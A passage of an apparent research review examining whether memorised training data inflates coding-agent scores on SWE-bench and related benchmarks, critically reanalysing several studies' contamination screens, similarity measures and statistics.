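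Faults like these lower the scores of models that do not know the developers' solution, and contamination can raise scores by exposing models to it. The two problems interact in tasks such as the scikit-learn one, whose test requires the exact wording of a warning that a model is more likely to produce if it has seen the solution. This interaction may help explain some later scores. Anthropic continued to report results on Verified after OpenAI stopped, and a table in R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.0% for its model Claude Fable 5 in June.

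A score of 95% means about 25 failures. Even if all of these were among the 82 or so faulty tasks, the model must have passed about 57 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or human. A strong model might pass some of them by following the project's naming conventions. Memory of the fix or of later versions of the code is a plausible explanation for the rest.

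### Screening for remembered solutions

Anthropic has tried to find the tasks its models may have memorised and to recalculate scores without them. The method is explained in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests and risks published in April 2026. Anthropic applied it to Verified, Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. The company had already tried to remove benchmark material from the training data, but it still saw signs of memorisation in all three benchmarks.

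The screen compares each patch the tested model writes to the reference patch. A Claude model, acting as auditor, estimates the probability that the tested model memorised the solution. Identical code counts as evidence if the tested model could reasonably have written something else, and so does a comment with the same distinctive wording. The auditor is told to ignore any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A simpler automatic rule also flags patches that copy long comments from the reference.

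If the screen flags any attempt by any of the models under comparison, Anthropic removes that task for all of them. Otherwise, a task that only an older model appears to have memorised would still count towards a newer model's score. Anthropic set its main threshold at a probability of 0.7, low enough to catch most suspicious tasks, even though this also removes some that were not memorised. This threshold removes between 8% and 15% of each benchmark.

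On the full Verified set, Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, a lead of 13.1 points. Removing the flagged tasks reduced the lead by at most 3.5 points on any of the three benchmarks, so at least 9.6 points remained on Verified. Anthropic also tried the full range of thresholds, found that Mythos Preview stayed well ahead throughout, and concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

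The screen found some sign of memorisation. As Anthropic relaxed the threshold and returned flagged tasks to the test, the older models' pass rates fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The flagged tasks therefore seem to be harder than average for the older models but not for Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder solutions. It could also mean that Mythos Preview is better at hard tasks.

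Anthropic's conclusion is about the difference between two models' scores, which can remain even if memorisation raises both. The headline figure of 93.9% still includes every flagged task.

Anthropic measured the effect of contamination differently for CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about reading charts. After finding the text of most of the questions and answers in its training data, it altered 100 items so that the right answers changed while the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, which suggests that memorised answers contributed little to their scores. This check is more informative than comparing patches because it shows whether scores change when a memorised answer no longer works.

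*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic also screened the three coding benchmarks for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. By September, Anthropic had stopped giving a Verified score in at least some of its reports. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers Pro, Multilingual and a version with images. Fable 5.1 scored 81.2% on Pro, compared with 80% for Fable 5. The section on these benchmarks does not give separate scores excluding flagged tasks.

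### Measuring similarity to the reference patch

SWE Atlas, a benchmark of 284 tasks from the company Scale AI, uses a simpler check that does not depend on an AI auditor. Agents must answer questions about a codebase, write tests or reorganise code. Experts wrote new descriptions for all the tasks, but the reorganisation tasks follow changes that developers had already made in public projects, so a model could have seen the solutions. The builders chose projects whose licences require anyone who distributes modified versions to share the code on the same terms. They expected AI companies to avoid training on such code, but accept that this is uncertain.

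Raghavendra and colleagues compared each successful solution with the reference patch. One of their measures is Jaccard similarity. If *A* is the set of lines that the model added and *B* is the set that the reference patch added, then

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which is the number of lines in both patches divided by the number of lines in either. The result is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. On the reorganisation tasks, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On the test-writing tasks, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 averaged between 0.08 and 0.11.

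The researchers take these averages as a sign that the models wrote their solutions independently. They say that solutions to the reorganisation tasks share a third to a half of their added lines with the reference patch, but this understates the overlap. If two patches each add 100 distinct lines and share 68 of them, they contain 132 distinct lines in total, so their similarity is 68/132, or about 0.52. For patches of equal length, the average for Opus 4.6 therefore means that about two-thirds of the lines are shared, and the average for GPT-5.4 means that about half are.

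Even this much overlap need not come from memory. Reorganising code often means moving existing lines to another file, and 64% of these tasks specify the interface that the new code must have, so two programmers working separately could easily produce similar patches. The test-writing tasks leave more choice, which may be why the similarity there is much lower.

An average can also hide a few copied solutions among many original ones. Raghavendra and colleagues say that memorisation would produce a cluster of scores near 1 and that the distribution they saw does not fit verbatim copying, but they publish only the averages. A comparison with fresh tasks would help readers interpret the results by showing how similar the patches are when a model cannot have seen the solution.

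The researchers also checked whether agents looked up solutions online during the test. Agents searched for the original code in only 4 of 210 attempts, all by OpenAI models, and all four attempts failed.

### Why these checks can miss knowledge of a repository

Both checks look for solutions that resemble the developers' own, but a model can benefit from knowing a repository without copying anything. Suppose a model starts on astropy-12907 already knowing which file and function to open. Its patch matches the developers' fix, but Anthropic's auditor should disregard the match because the change is so small and obvious.

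A model that had never seen Astropy could search through dozens of files and submit the same patch as a model that knew the repository. Comparing the patches would not show that the two models found the bug in different ways. If the unfamiliar model ran out of time before it found the right file and failed the task, the screen would still not flag the task, even though the familiar model's higher score would come entirely from knowing the repository.

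Removing the flagged tasks does not change which projects the benchmark uses, so a model that knows Django well can still use that knowledge on every remaining Django task.

Comparing two models makes this kind of knowledge even harder to detect. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from the same company and probably trained on much of the same public code. If knowing the benchmark's repositories raised each model's score by ten points, the difference between their scores would not change.

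## The view that memorised code barely changes the scores

Researchers can test the effect of memorisation by identifying which code a model has memorised and comparing its results there with its results elsewhere. This is more direct than comparing patches, which can show whether a model copied a fix but not how much it gains from knowing a project. Two groups published tests of this kind in autumn 2026, and neither found that models did clearly better on memorised code. Their results support the view that models remember public code, but that this memory adds little once an agent can read the project and run its tests.

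On this view, memory mostly gives an agent information it could have found anyway, and doesn't help if the agent looks in the wrong place. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that all ten leading leaderboard entries failed, even though the fixes were probably in the models' training data. In 16 of them, the agents did not find the bug. In django-14792, for example, the developers fixed a time-zone problem with one line in the function `_get_timezone_name`. An agent running ByteDance's Doubao-Seed model instead rewrote a function in Django's PostgreSQL code.

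Having seen a repository in training seems to matter more when a model only has to continue a piece of code. On RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that the rate of exact matches was up to 60% higher for repositories in the training set than for others. But an agent fixing a bug needs code that works, and that code can differ from what the developers wrote.

### Testing for memory in 140 repositories

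*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) mainly tests whether coding agents notice their own mistakes during a long job. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 public Python projects. An agent gets each request in a new conversation and works on the code left by its earlier answers. It completes a chain if the final code passes all the hidden tests. Each of ten models attempted every chain eight times, and completion rates ranged from 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

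The models could have trained on nearly all of this code. Of the 4,404 distinct requests, only one is newer than the earliest training cutoff that the researchers compared. The agents worked offline, and the researchers had removed all later versions of the code from the projects' stored history, so an agent could know the developers' solution only from training.

Cuadron and Gupta tested what the models remembered by showing them the first 40% of a block of changes from a reference patch and asking for the rest. They counted a continuation as near-verbatim if its similarity to the developers' text was at least 0.9, where 1 means identical. They also ran the test on other code from the same repositories that was older than each model's cutoff.

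| Model | Benchmark changes reproduced | Other old code reproduced | Chains completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 of 407 (19.2%) | 13.8% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 of 126 (15.1%) | 14.5% | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38 of 270 (14.1%) | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 of 406 (4.9%) | 3.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 407 (1.7%) | 1.7% | 53.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 3 of 407 (0.7%) | 0.9% | 44.2% |

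The four other models, from OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, reproduced at most 1.5% of the benchmark changes. They did about as well on code written after their training cutoffs, which they cannot have memorised. A rate of 1% or 2% is therefore roughly what a good programmer could get by guessing, while the rates for Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Opus 5 show actual memorisation.

No model clearly remembered the benchmark's changes better than other old code from the same projects. The within-repository difference for Opus 5.5 was 4 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to +10.2). We would expect this if the models had learned the projects in general rather than these particular changes. But BOBA-Bench is new, so we can infer little from this result about SWE-bench, whose tasks people have discussed online since 2023.

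The memorised text rarely appeared in the agents' work. Opus 5.5 had reproduced 27 blocks of changes exactly in the probe, but when given the same requests in the benchmark, it produced solutions that contained on average only 20% of those lines. Solutions that closely resembled the developers' patches passed about as often as those that resembled them least. One likely reason is that an agent partway through a chain is working on its own code, which the developers' patch may no longer fit.

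Like the similarity check by Raghavendra and colleagues, this comparison detects only copied text. The researchers therefore also took each model's completion rate on the repositories where it had reproduced code near-verbatim and subtracted its rate on the rest. A positive difference means the model did better on the repositories it had memorised.

| Model | Memorised repositories | Difference in completion (points) | 95% interval |
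|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | −4.6 | −17.6 to +7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | +8.9 | −4.6 to +21.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | −7.2 | −24.4 to +10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | +10.6 | −7.3 to +28.4 |

Two models did better on the memorised repositories and two did worse. All four intervals include zero. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that the models have memorised code from these repositories, but they find no evidence, within these limits, that this changes the ranking.

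### What the wide intervals leave open

A 95% interval is, roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. For Opus 5, that range includes both no effect and an advantage of more than 20 points. The researchers themselves note that "nonsignificance is not equivalence". To show that memory makes no practical difference, they would need a narrow interval around zero, for example from −2 to +2.

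The upper ends of the intervals give an idea of how much memory could be adding to the scores. Opus 5.5 had memorised 56 of the 140 repositories, or 40%. If memory raised its completion rate on those by 7.9 points, the upper end of its interval, its overall score would be about 3.2 points higher. The same calculation for Opus 5 gives about 5.2 points, which would matter in a comparison with Opus 5.5, because the two are only 5.1 points apart. But even without those points, Opus 5 would stay ahead of GPT-6 Astra. These estimates assume that the repositories count equally and that the memorised ones are otherwise like the rest.

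The intervals are wide because the chains differ greatly in difficulty and making eight attempts at each one does not add repositories. On the first attempt, 16% of the chains were completed by all ten models and another 16% by none. A few unusually easy or hard projects in the memorised group can therefore shift the difference by several points.

The division into memorised and other repositories is also rough. The researchers got about three answers per repository from Opus 5.5 and fewer than one on average from Fable 5. Fable 5's 19 successes correspond to 19 repositories, so a single success seems to have been enough to count a repository as memorised. The other repositories, which serve as the comparison group, probably include some that the models know well but that the small sample missed. This would make a real benefit from memorisation look smaller.

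Memorised projects may also be harder, which could cancel the benefit of memory. This could happen if models mainly memorise large, widely copied projects and those projects have more difficult chains. The results of a model that had memorised little would help to check this. For example, if GPT-6 Astra did ten points worse on Opus 5.5's 56 memorised repositories than on the others, Opus 5.5's deficit of only 4.6 points would suggest that memory had helped it.

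Two features of BOBA-Bench also make knowledge of a repository less useful than it would be on SWE-bench. First, a language model wrote the requests from the developers' tests and was told to name the modules, classes and functions that those tests use. An agent therefore often knows where to start, whereas a SWE-bench issue may describe only a symptom. Second, according to another model's labels, 44% of the first failures in a chain came from breaking something that already worked. This was usually code the agent had written for an earlier request, so remembering the developers' version of the project would not help much.

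### Writing a project from nothing

Memorised code should help an agent most when it has no code to read. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave agents an empty folder and a written specification, and asked them to build a complete project. The 186 tasks reproduce the main functions of real GitHub projects in 11 programming languages, with a median of about 7,400 lines of code. The agents worked offline, and a project had to pass every hidden test.

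For each of 13 models, the researchers measured how much of its code matched the original. If *G* is the collection of all 12-token sequences in the model's code and *R* is the same for the original project, then

containment = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|.

This measure is the share of the model's 12-token sequences that also occur in the original, counting each repeat separately. Liang and colleagues used a similar measure with five-token sequences, which are much more likely to match by chance.

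Containment exceeded 50% on 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5, 25 for Opus 5 and 24 for Opus 4.8. In the most extreme cases, about 98% of the sequences matched. Eight of the other ten models did not reach 50% on any task. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, was one of these eight, with a maximum of 33%.

Yet high containment did not reliably go with a higher resolve rate. Fable 5's resolve rate was 0.6 points lower on the high-containment tasks than on the remaining tasks, while Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher and Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher. A project can match most of the original and still fail because of one wrong detail.

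Ding and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences. For Opus 5, a rough calculation that treats the tasks as independent gives a margin of about 20 points either way, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or none. They conclude only that extensive overlap is far from guaranteeing that a model solves the task. That is true, but memorisation could still raise the chance of success considerably.

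Comparisons between models better support the view that a high score does not require memorised text. Opus 4.8 solved 51.9% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra solved 51.8%, although Terra's containment never exceeded 23%. On BOBA-Bench, GPT-6 Astra completed slightly more chains than Fable 5 while reproducing far less of the developers' code.

These comparisons cover only text that a model can and will reproduce. Opus 5 refused about a third of the requests in the BOBA-Bench probe, and other models may avoid copying code without openly refusing. A model can also know how a project is arranged without being able to recite its code. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini often named the right file but reproduced very little of the developers' code, so a test based on reciting code would class it as having little memory of these projects.

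### Re-scoring the SWE-bench leaderboard

Wu and colleagues removed tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen, then recalculated its resolve rate. They used published results from SWE-bench Verified leaderboard entries up to October 2025. They first tested whether the model had trained on a task's repository, then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If it was, they removed the task. This left 128 to 174 of the 500 tasks, depending on the model.

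They report the loss relative to the original resolve rate, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as a 20% loss. The table shows the best leaderboard entry for six of the models.

| Model | Release | All tasks | Remaining tasks | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 9.5 | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 13.9 | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 42.0% | 26.4% | 15.6 | 37.2% |
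| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 68.2% | 58.9% | 9.3 | 13.7% |
| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 4.1 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 7.4 | 10.3% |

The relative loss fell from 42.5% for GPT-4, the only 2023 model in the comparison, to 5.2% for one 2025 model. Wu and colleagues emphasise this decline and read it as a sign that newer models generalise better, which would mean that memory of the fixes matters less as models improve. But the other five 2025 models had relative losses of 8.7% to 14.7%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lost more percentage points than GPT-4 did. The relative figures make the decline look steeper and steadier because GPT-4 solved so few tasks.

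Part of each loss also comes from the remaining tasks being harder. The reviewers of Verified estimated how long each task would take a developer. Tasks estimated at one to four hours make up 8.4% of the full benchmark, but 14.4% of the tasks that remained for Doubao-Seed. If the model's success rate at each level of difficulty had stayed the same, it would have resolved 76.3% of the remaining tasks. The harder mix therefore explains about 2.5 of the 4.1 points it lost, and the other 1.6 points amount to about three tasks.

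After the same adjustment, GPT-4 still loses about 7 points. The changed mix therefore does not fully explain the difference between the oldest and newest models, and the adjusted figures for Doubao-Seed fit the view that remembered fixes contributed little to its score.

### The larger drop on hard tasks

On tasks estimated to take one to four hours, however, all ten leading entries had a relative loss of between 20% and 29%. Wu and colleagues infer that models rely more on memory as bugs become harder.

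Doubao-Seed originally resolved 19 of the 42 tasks in this group, or 45.2%. After the removal of 17 tasks, it had resolved 9 of the remaining 25, or 36%. The relative loss is

(45.2 − 36.0) / 45.2 ≈ 20.4%.

At its original rate, the model would have resolved about 11.3 of the 25 tasks, so the loss comes from two or three tasks. Two more successes would have reduced the loss to 2.7%, and with three more the score would have risen. A random selection of 25 of the 42 tasks would include nine or fewer of the model's original successes about one time in eight.

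Similar losses across ten entries are weaker evidence than their number may suggest, because seven of the entries use Claude 4 models and all ten were tested on largely the same small set of tasks. If the remaining tasks happened to be harder, all ten entries would show a loss, regardless of what the models had memorised.

Agents' results also vary from run to run. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, tested whether reminding a small Gemma 4 agent of its last finding would help it solve coding tasks. On the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without it, an apparent gain of 8.3 percentage points. The gain disappeared after 50 more tasks, when the agent had solved 47 of the 98 with the reminder and 48 without it. When the agent repeated a task, the result changed about a fifth of the time. If the leading agents were equally variable, a second run would change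 about five results out of 25, twice the number that account for the loss on hard tasks.

The way the method selects tasks may also make the loss look too large. Nearly all the models have training cutoffs later than the newest task in Verified, so if a fix was missing from the project's code at the cutoff, developers had usually removed or rewritten it. Such fixes may come from complicated parts of the project, or may have been incomplete. Tasks with such fixes could therefore be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

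Another bias works in the opposite direction, because a model may have trained on an older copy of the project that still contained the fix, or on an online discussion of it. Wu and colleagues found such copies in The Stack v2 for about 3% of Verified tasks. They argue that the loss supports their method even though it misses these cases, but a difference in difficulty would produce the same loss. Testing a model trained before any of the fixes existed would help, because any gap between its results on the removed and remaining tasks could not come from having seen the solutions.

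The re-scoring is even less informative about repository-level memorisation because, as with Anthropic's screen, the remaining tasks still come from the benchmark's own repositories. Wu and colleagues found signs that every closed model they analysed had trained on all twelve repositories. A small drop in score is therefore evidence that models do not rely heavily on remembered fixes, but many of their successes could still come from knowing the projects.

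### Benefits that an average can hide

Researchers who think memory matters can also reply that the resolve rate is too crude to show its benefits, because knowing a project may save an agent steps and money without changing whether it fixes the bug. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* reports this pattern on fresh tasks, where disguising the repository left the resolve rate unchanged but made the agents more expensive to run.

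Both of the 2026 tests gave agents plenty of time to search. BOBA-Bench set no limit on model calls and allowed two hours for running commands in each chain. E2E-SWE allowed 1,000 turns, which no agent used up. With tighter limits, some agents would fail because they ran out of time or turns while doing the extra searching, and memorised code would start to affect the score.

An effect limited to hard tasks would also be difficult to see in an overall score. Only 42 of the 500 tasks in Verified are estimated to take one to four hours. If memorisation raised a model's success rate on those by 20 points and had no effect elsewhere, the overall score would rise by less than 2 points, which is too small for any of these comparisons to detect reliably.

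Memory could help on some tasks and do harm on others. An agent might find a file faster because it knows the project, but then write code for a later version than the one it was given. Average completion rates would show only the net effect, but the agents' recorded steps could help separate the two. Cuadron and Gupta have published the records of all their runs, so other researchers could check whether agents take fewer steps to find the right code in the repositories they have memorised.

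## Whether the gap survives a fair comparison of repositories and dates

Models may score lower on outside repositories because the tasks there are harder. The drop would then come from how researchers chose the tasks rather than from memorisation. Coding tasks vary so much in difficulty that scores on two sets collected without any matching could easily differ by 15 or 20 points.

In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) measured how much difficulty depends on countable features. They used the records of an agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model from Alibaba, on 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories. The agent tried each task about five times on average. It succeeded on every attempt for 49.8% of the tasks and on no attempt for 32.5%, so luck decided relatively few outcomes.

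The researchers described each task by 54 features, such as the number of separate places the reference patch edits, the number of files in the repository and the length of the issue. They trained statistical models on four-fifths of the tasks and tested them on the rest. The best result was an AUC of 0.863, which means that, given one task the agent solved and one it didn't, the statistical model would pick out the solved one about 86% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Most of the predictive power came from how scattered the patch was and how large the repository was.

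The result for scattered patches supports the sceptical view, because it has no obvious connection with memory. The result for repository size is harder to interpret. Al-Haque and Johnson divided the data by task, so most of the repositories in the test data also appeared in the training data. A project's file count and total size nearly identify it, so a statistical model could learn that the agent does well on a certain project without learning why. The agent's familiarity with the project might be part of the reason. Most of the tasks also involve bugs that researchers inserted into working code, and real issues may behave differently.

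### Differences between the projects

Liang and colleagues give no file counts or issue lengths for the seven outside projects (NumPy, pandas, PyTorch, SciPy, Jupyter Notebook, aiohttp and Celery), even in their December revision. But file counts alone would not show whether the tasks are equally difficult. Pylint has about two and a half times as many Python files as Matplotlib but well under half as many lines of Python, because many of its files are tiny. When a model has to name a file it has not been shown, the number of files probably matters less than how easily the words in a bug report lead to the right one. In pandas, the code behind a complaint about a table may be in `frame.py`, which defines tables, or in `generic.py`, which holds code that tables and single columns share. Django's files can also be hard to tell apart, since it has a separate `operations.py` for each type of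 database it supports. Al-Haque and Johnson count such duplicate filenames and measure how deeply a project nests its folders. The same measurements for Django, pandas, NumPy and PyTorch would show whether one layout is easier to guess than another.

The prompt in the file-naming experiment asks for a Python file, which could put the outside repositories at a disadvantage. Django and SymPy are almost entirely Python, but PyTorch and NumPy do much of their numerical work in C or C++, and part of pandas is in Cython, a related language with its own file type. If a fix changes only non-Python files, a model that follows the instructions can't give a correct answer. Unless Liang and colleagues removed these tasks, the tasks lower the scores on outside repositories for reasons unrelated to memorisation. They would have to make up about a quarter of the outside tasks to explain the whole gap with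 Verified on unfiltered issues. That seems high, but a smaller share could still account for several points.

Only the comparisons among Python issues are worth pursuing, because those with C# and with RefactorBench are too uneven to help. Fixes, for example, can differ greatly in size between benchmarks in different languages. According to *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026), the average fix in a benchmark of Rust tasks changes 9.8 files in 9.9 separate places. The averages for Verified are 1.25 files and 2.46 places.

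### Separating the repository from the date

The SWE-bench Verified tasks and the outside tasks differ in repository and possibly in date. A fair test would include old and new issues from both benchmark and outside repositories. Liang and colleagues have at most three of these four groups.

The table below shows averages across the ten models, calculated from the chart labels in the December revision. Figures in brackets show filtered accuracy. The outside tasks appear twice because the revision does not give their dates.

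| Share of files named correctly | Older issues | Newer issues |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark repositories | 67.0% (58.5%) | 50.0% (39.0%) |
| Outside repositories, if those tasks are old | 50.4% (37.4%) | No data |
| Outside repositories, if those tasks are new | No data | 50.4% (37.4%) |

The average falls by 17 points from Verified to the newer issues in the benchmark's own repositories, and does not fall further from those issues to the outside repositories. After filtering, the two differences are 19.5 and 1.6 points, so more than nine-tenths of the gap between Verified and the outside repositories appears within the benchmark's own repositories. At face value, the age of the issue seems to matter a great deal and the repository hardly at all.

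The charts in both versions show similar scores for the newer issues and the outside repositories, and the range for the newer issues in the December revision's text is probably a mistake. The text puts the newer issues at 50–68% and the outside repositories below 53%, which looks like a steady decline from Verified through the newer issues to the outside projects. However, ten scores between 50% and 68% cannot average 50.0% unless every one of them is 50%. The June version's chart has the newer issues at 43–59%, which doesn't match the text either. June's filtered averages, about 39% for the newer issues and 38% for the outside repositories, are almost the same as December's, even though the researchers describe a different selection of tasks.

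Which set is easier also varies by model. In June, after filtering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the right file for 44% of the outside issues and 35% of the newer issues from benchmark repositories. Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 36% of the outside issues and 45% of the newer ones. If models had memorised the benchmark's repositories much better than pandas and PyTorch, most of them should do clearly better on new Django issues.

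The samples are too small to rule out a moderate advantage. With 217 newer issues and 245 outside tasks, the difference between a single model's two scores has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Averaging over ten models narrows the margin only a little if they tend to fail on the same issues. The 17-point drop between Verified and the newer issues, with a margin of about eight points, is much harder to attribute to chance.

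### Why the dates of the outside tasks matter

The near-tie between newer issues and outside tasks has two quite different meanings, depending on when the outside issues date from.

If the outside tasks are old, Verified and the outside set are similar in age, and the 17-point gap between them reflects a difference between the repositories or between the tasks in them. The data lack a score for new issues in outside repositories. If models got about 50% of those right too, only the old benchmark tasks would have a higher score, as they would if models had memorised those particular tasks. If models got about 33%, scores would be 17 points lower on new issues than on old ones in both groups of repositories, and the benchmark's repositories would keep a 17-point advantage at either age. That second result would be good evidence for repository-level memorisation, but the existing data are consistent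 with both.

If the outside tasks are instead new, then models do equally well on new issues from both groups of repositories, and the missing score is for old outside issues. A score near 67% would mean that models know older code better everywhere, while a score near 50% would again suggest that they memorised the benchmark's tasks. In either case, special familiarity with the twelve repositories would explain little of the gap.

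In June, Liang and colleagues drew their outside tasks from the earliest issues of pandas and PyTorch. If they did the same for the five projects they added, those outside tasks are also old, and the near-tie in the table is no evidence against repository-level memorisation. In that case, the charts undermine the claim of a steady decline but don't settle the main claim.

Scores on very early issues are hard to interpret because projects rename and move their files. In 2019, for example, scikit-learn renamed `ridge.py` to `_ridge.py`. A model that knew only the present layout would give the wrong answer for an issue from before the change. The earliest issues predate the most changes of this kind, so a low score on early pandas issues could mean that a model knows pandas well as it is today but poorly as it was a decade ago.

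Human screening of the Verified tasks explains little of the drop between old and new issues within the benchmark's repositories. The 200 other SWE-bench tasks date from the same years but are not in Verified, and the models' filtered average on them in June was within about three points of their Verified score. Hints in the issues do not explain the drop either, because 29% of the newer issues in the June set named a file that the developers changed, compared with 27% in Verified. A different mix of projects is also an unlikely cause, since the newer issues in June came from Django, SymPy and scikit-learn, which dominate Verified too.

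The remaining possible explanations for the gap are that models remember individual tasks, that they know older code better in general, and that bugs in these projects have become harder to locate. The function-rewriting experiment suggests that models remember individual solutions.

### New issues from both groups of repositories

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison missing from Liang and colleagues' data. The benchmark has 1,319 tasks, collected automatically from issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025 in 93 Python repositories with more than 1,000 stars each. Eight of these repositories are among the twelve in SWE-bench. Agents have full access to the code and must fix the bug, so the results measure resolve rates and not just the ability to name files.

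The best agent Zhang and colleagues tried was the open-source OpenHands running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. It resolved 19.25% of the tasks in SWE-bench-Live and, with the same settings, 43.20% of those in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers suggest that agents may have overfitted to SWE-bench.

Larger fixes in SWE-bench-Live explain part of that drop. They change 3.3 files on average, compared with 1.25 in Verified. The agent resolved 48% of tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix involved at least three files or more than a hundred lines. It resolved none whose fix involved seven or more files. Human reviewers had also removed many unclear issues and unfair tests from Verified, whereas nobody screened SWE-bench-Live by hand.

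Splitting SWE-bench-Live by repository avoids these problems, since the same procedure produced all its tasks and they all date from the same sixteen months:

| Origin of the task | Tasks | Average Python files | Average lines of Python | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench repositories | 216 | 744 | 223,000 | 22.96% |
| Other repositories | 1,103 | 383 | 68,000 | 18.89% |

The agent scored 4.1 points higher on the benchmark's repositories, even though they are larger and large projects are usually harder. Zhang and colleagues think this supports the idea that developers have, perhaps unintentionally, optimised agents for SWE-bench's projects.

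A difference this small could easily be chance. If each task counts as an independent trial, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.2296 × 0.7704 / 216 + 0.1889 × 0.8111 / 1103) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from −2 to +10 points. The data are therefore compatible with a slight disadvantage on the benchmark's repositories, with no difference, or with an advantage large enough to change the order of a leaderboard.

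The two resolve rates also don't match the other reported figures. Their average, weighted by the number of tasks, is 19.56%, not the reported 19.25%, and 22.96% of 216 is not a whole number of tasks. The discrepancy is about four tasks out of 1,319, which matters because the whole advantage is only about nine tasks. The agent resolved about 50 of the 216 tasks, and would have resolved 41 at the rate for other repositories.

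### How much depends on a few projects

The interval of −2 to +10 is too narrow, because tasks from one project tend to resemble each other. Four projects supply 210 of the 216 tasks from SWE-bench's repositories: Matplotlib (85), Pylint (57), Sphinx (39) and xarray (29). SymPy and Flask supply two each, and pytest and Requests one each. If Matplotlib's bugs happened to suit the agent and raised its resolve rate there by ten points, that alone would produce nearly all of the nine extra successes.

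The comparison omits Django, scikit-learn, Astropy and seaborn. Because Django supplies nearly half of Verified, a comparison without it could miss most of the effect of familiarity. It could also exaggerate the effect if models are especially familiar with Matplotlib.

The table's averages also somewhat understate the size of the other repositories, because they seem to count each project once, while some of the largest projects supply the most tasks. Conan, the package manager, has 1,056 Python files and supplies 136 tasks, while cfn-lint, a tool for checking Amazon cloud templates, has 2,422 files and supplies 102. When each project is weighted by its number of tasks, the other repositories average about 700 files and 99,000 lines, against about 1,140 files and 188,000 lines for SWE-bench's. SWE-bench's projects are still larger, but the difference in lines shrinks from more than threefold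 to less than twofold.

A comparison of large projects favours the repository-level view more than the 4.1 points do. Zhang and colleagues report that the resolve rate rarely exceeded 5% in projects with more than 500 Python files. Yet 183 of the 216 benchmark tasks come from four such projects: Matplotlib, Pylint, Sphinx and SymPy. Even if the agent had resolved every task from the four smaller projects, it would still have had to resolve about 17 of the 183, or 9%. If it resolved a third of the tasks from the smaller projects, the figure for the large ones would be about 21%. The agent therefore seems to do much better on SWE-bench's large projects than on other projects of their size, as one would expect if the model had memorised those repositories.

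The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because eight of the 21 large projects outside SWE-bench have three tasks or fewer. An agent that resolves a fifth of all tasks will usually resolve none in a project with only one or two. It would be fairer to compare Matplotlib, Pylint and Sphinx with Conan, cfn-lint and the machine-learning library Keras, which has 900 files and 48 tasks. That comparison would also have to account for the size of the fixes, which the published split does not.

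More data of the same kind would help only slowly. If the two resolve rates stayed the same, the benchmark group would need about 600 tasks for the simple interval to exclude zero, and more than that because tasks from the same project resemble each other. The survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026) lists SWE-bench-Live at 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories. Even if all 246 additional tasks had come from SWE-bench's projects, the group would have only 462.

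An advantage of a few points in resolve rate is compatible with a much larger advantage in naming files. On SWE-bench-Live, the agent edited exactly the right set of files in 48% of tasks but resolved only 19%. So in at least 29% of tasks it found the right files and still failed, and knowing in advance where a project keeps its code would not have prevented those failures.

### Whether new issues are really unseen

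Sorting issues into old and new is useful only if the model has not seen the new ones. Prathifkumar and colleagues give Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training cutoff as November 2024, so roughly two-thirds of the period SWE-bench-Live covers falls before the cutoff. Most of its tasks are newer than SWE-bench's but are not fresh for this model.

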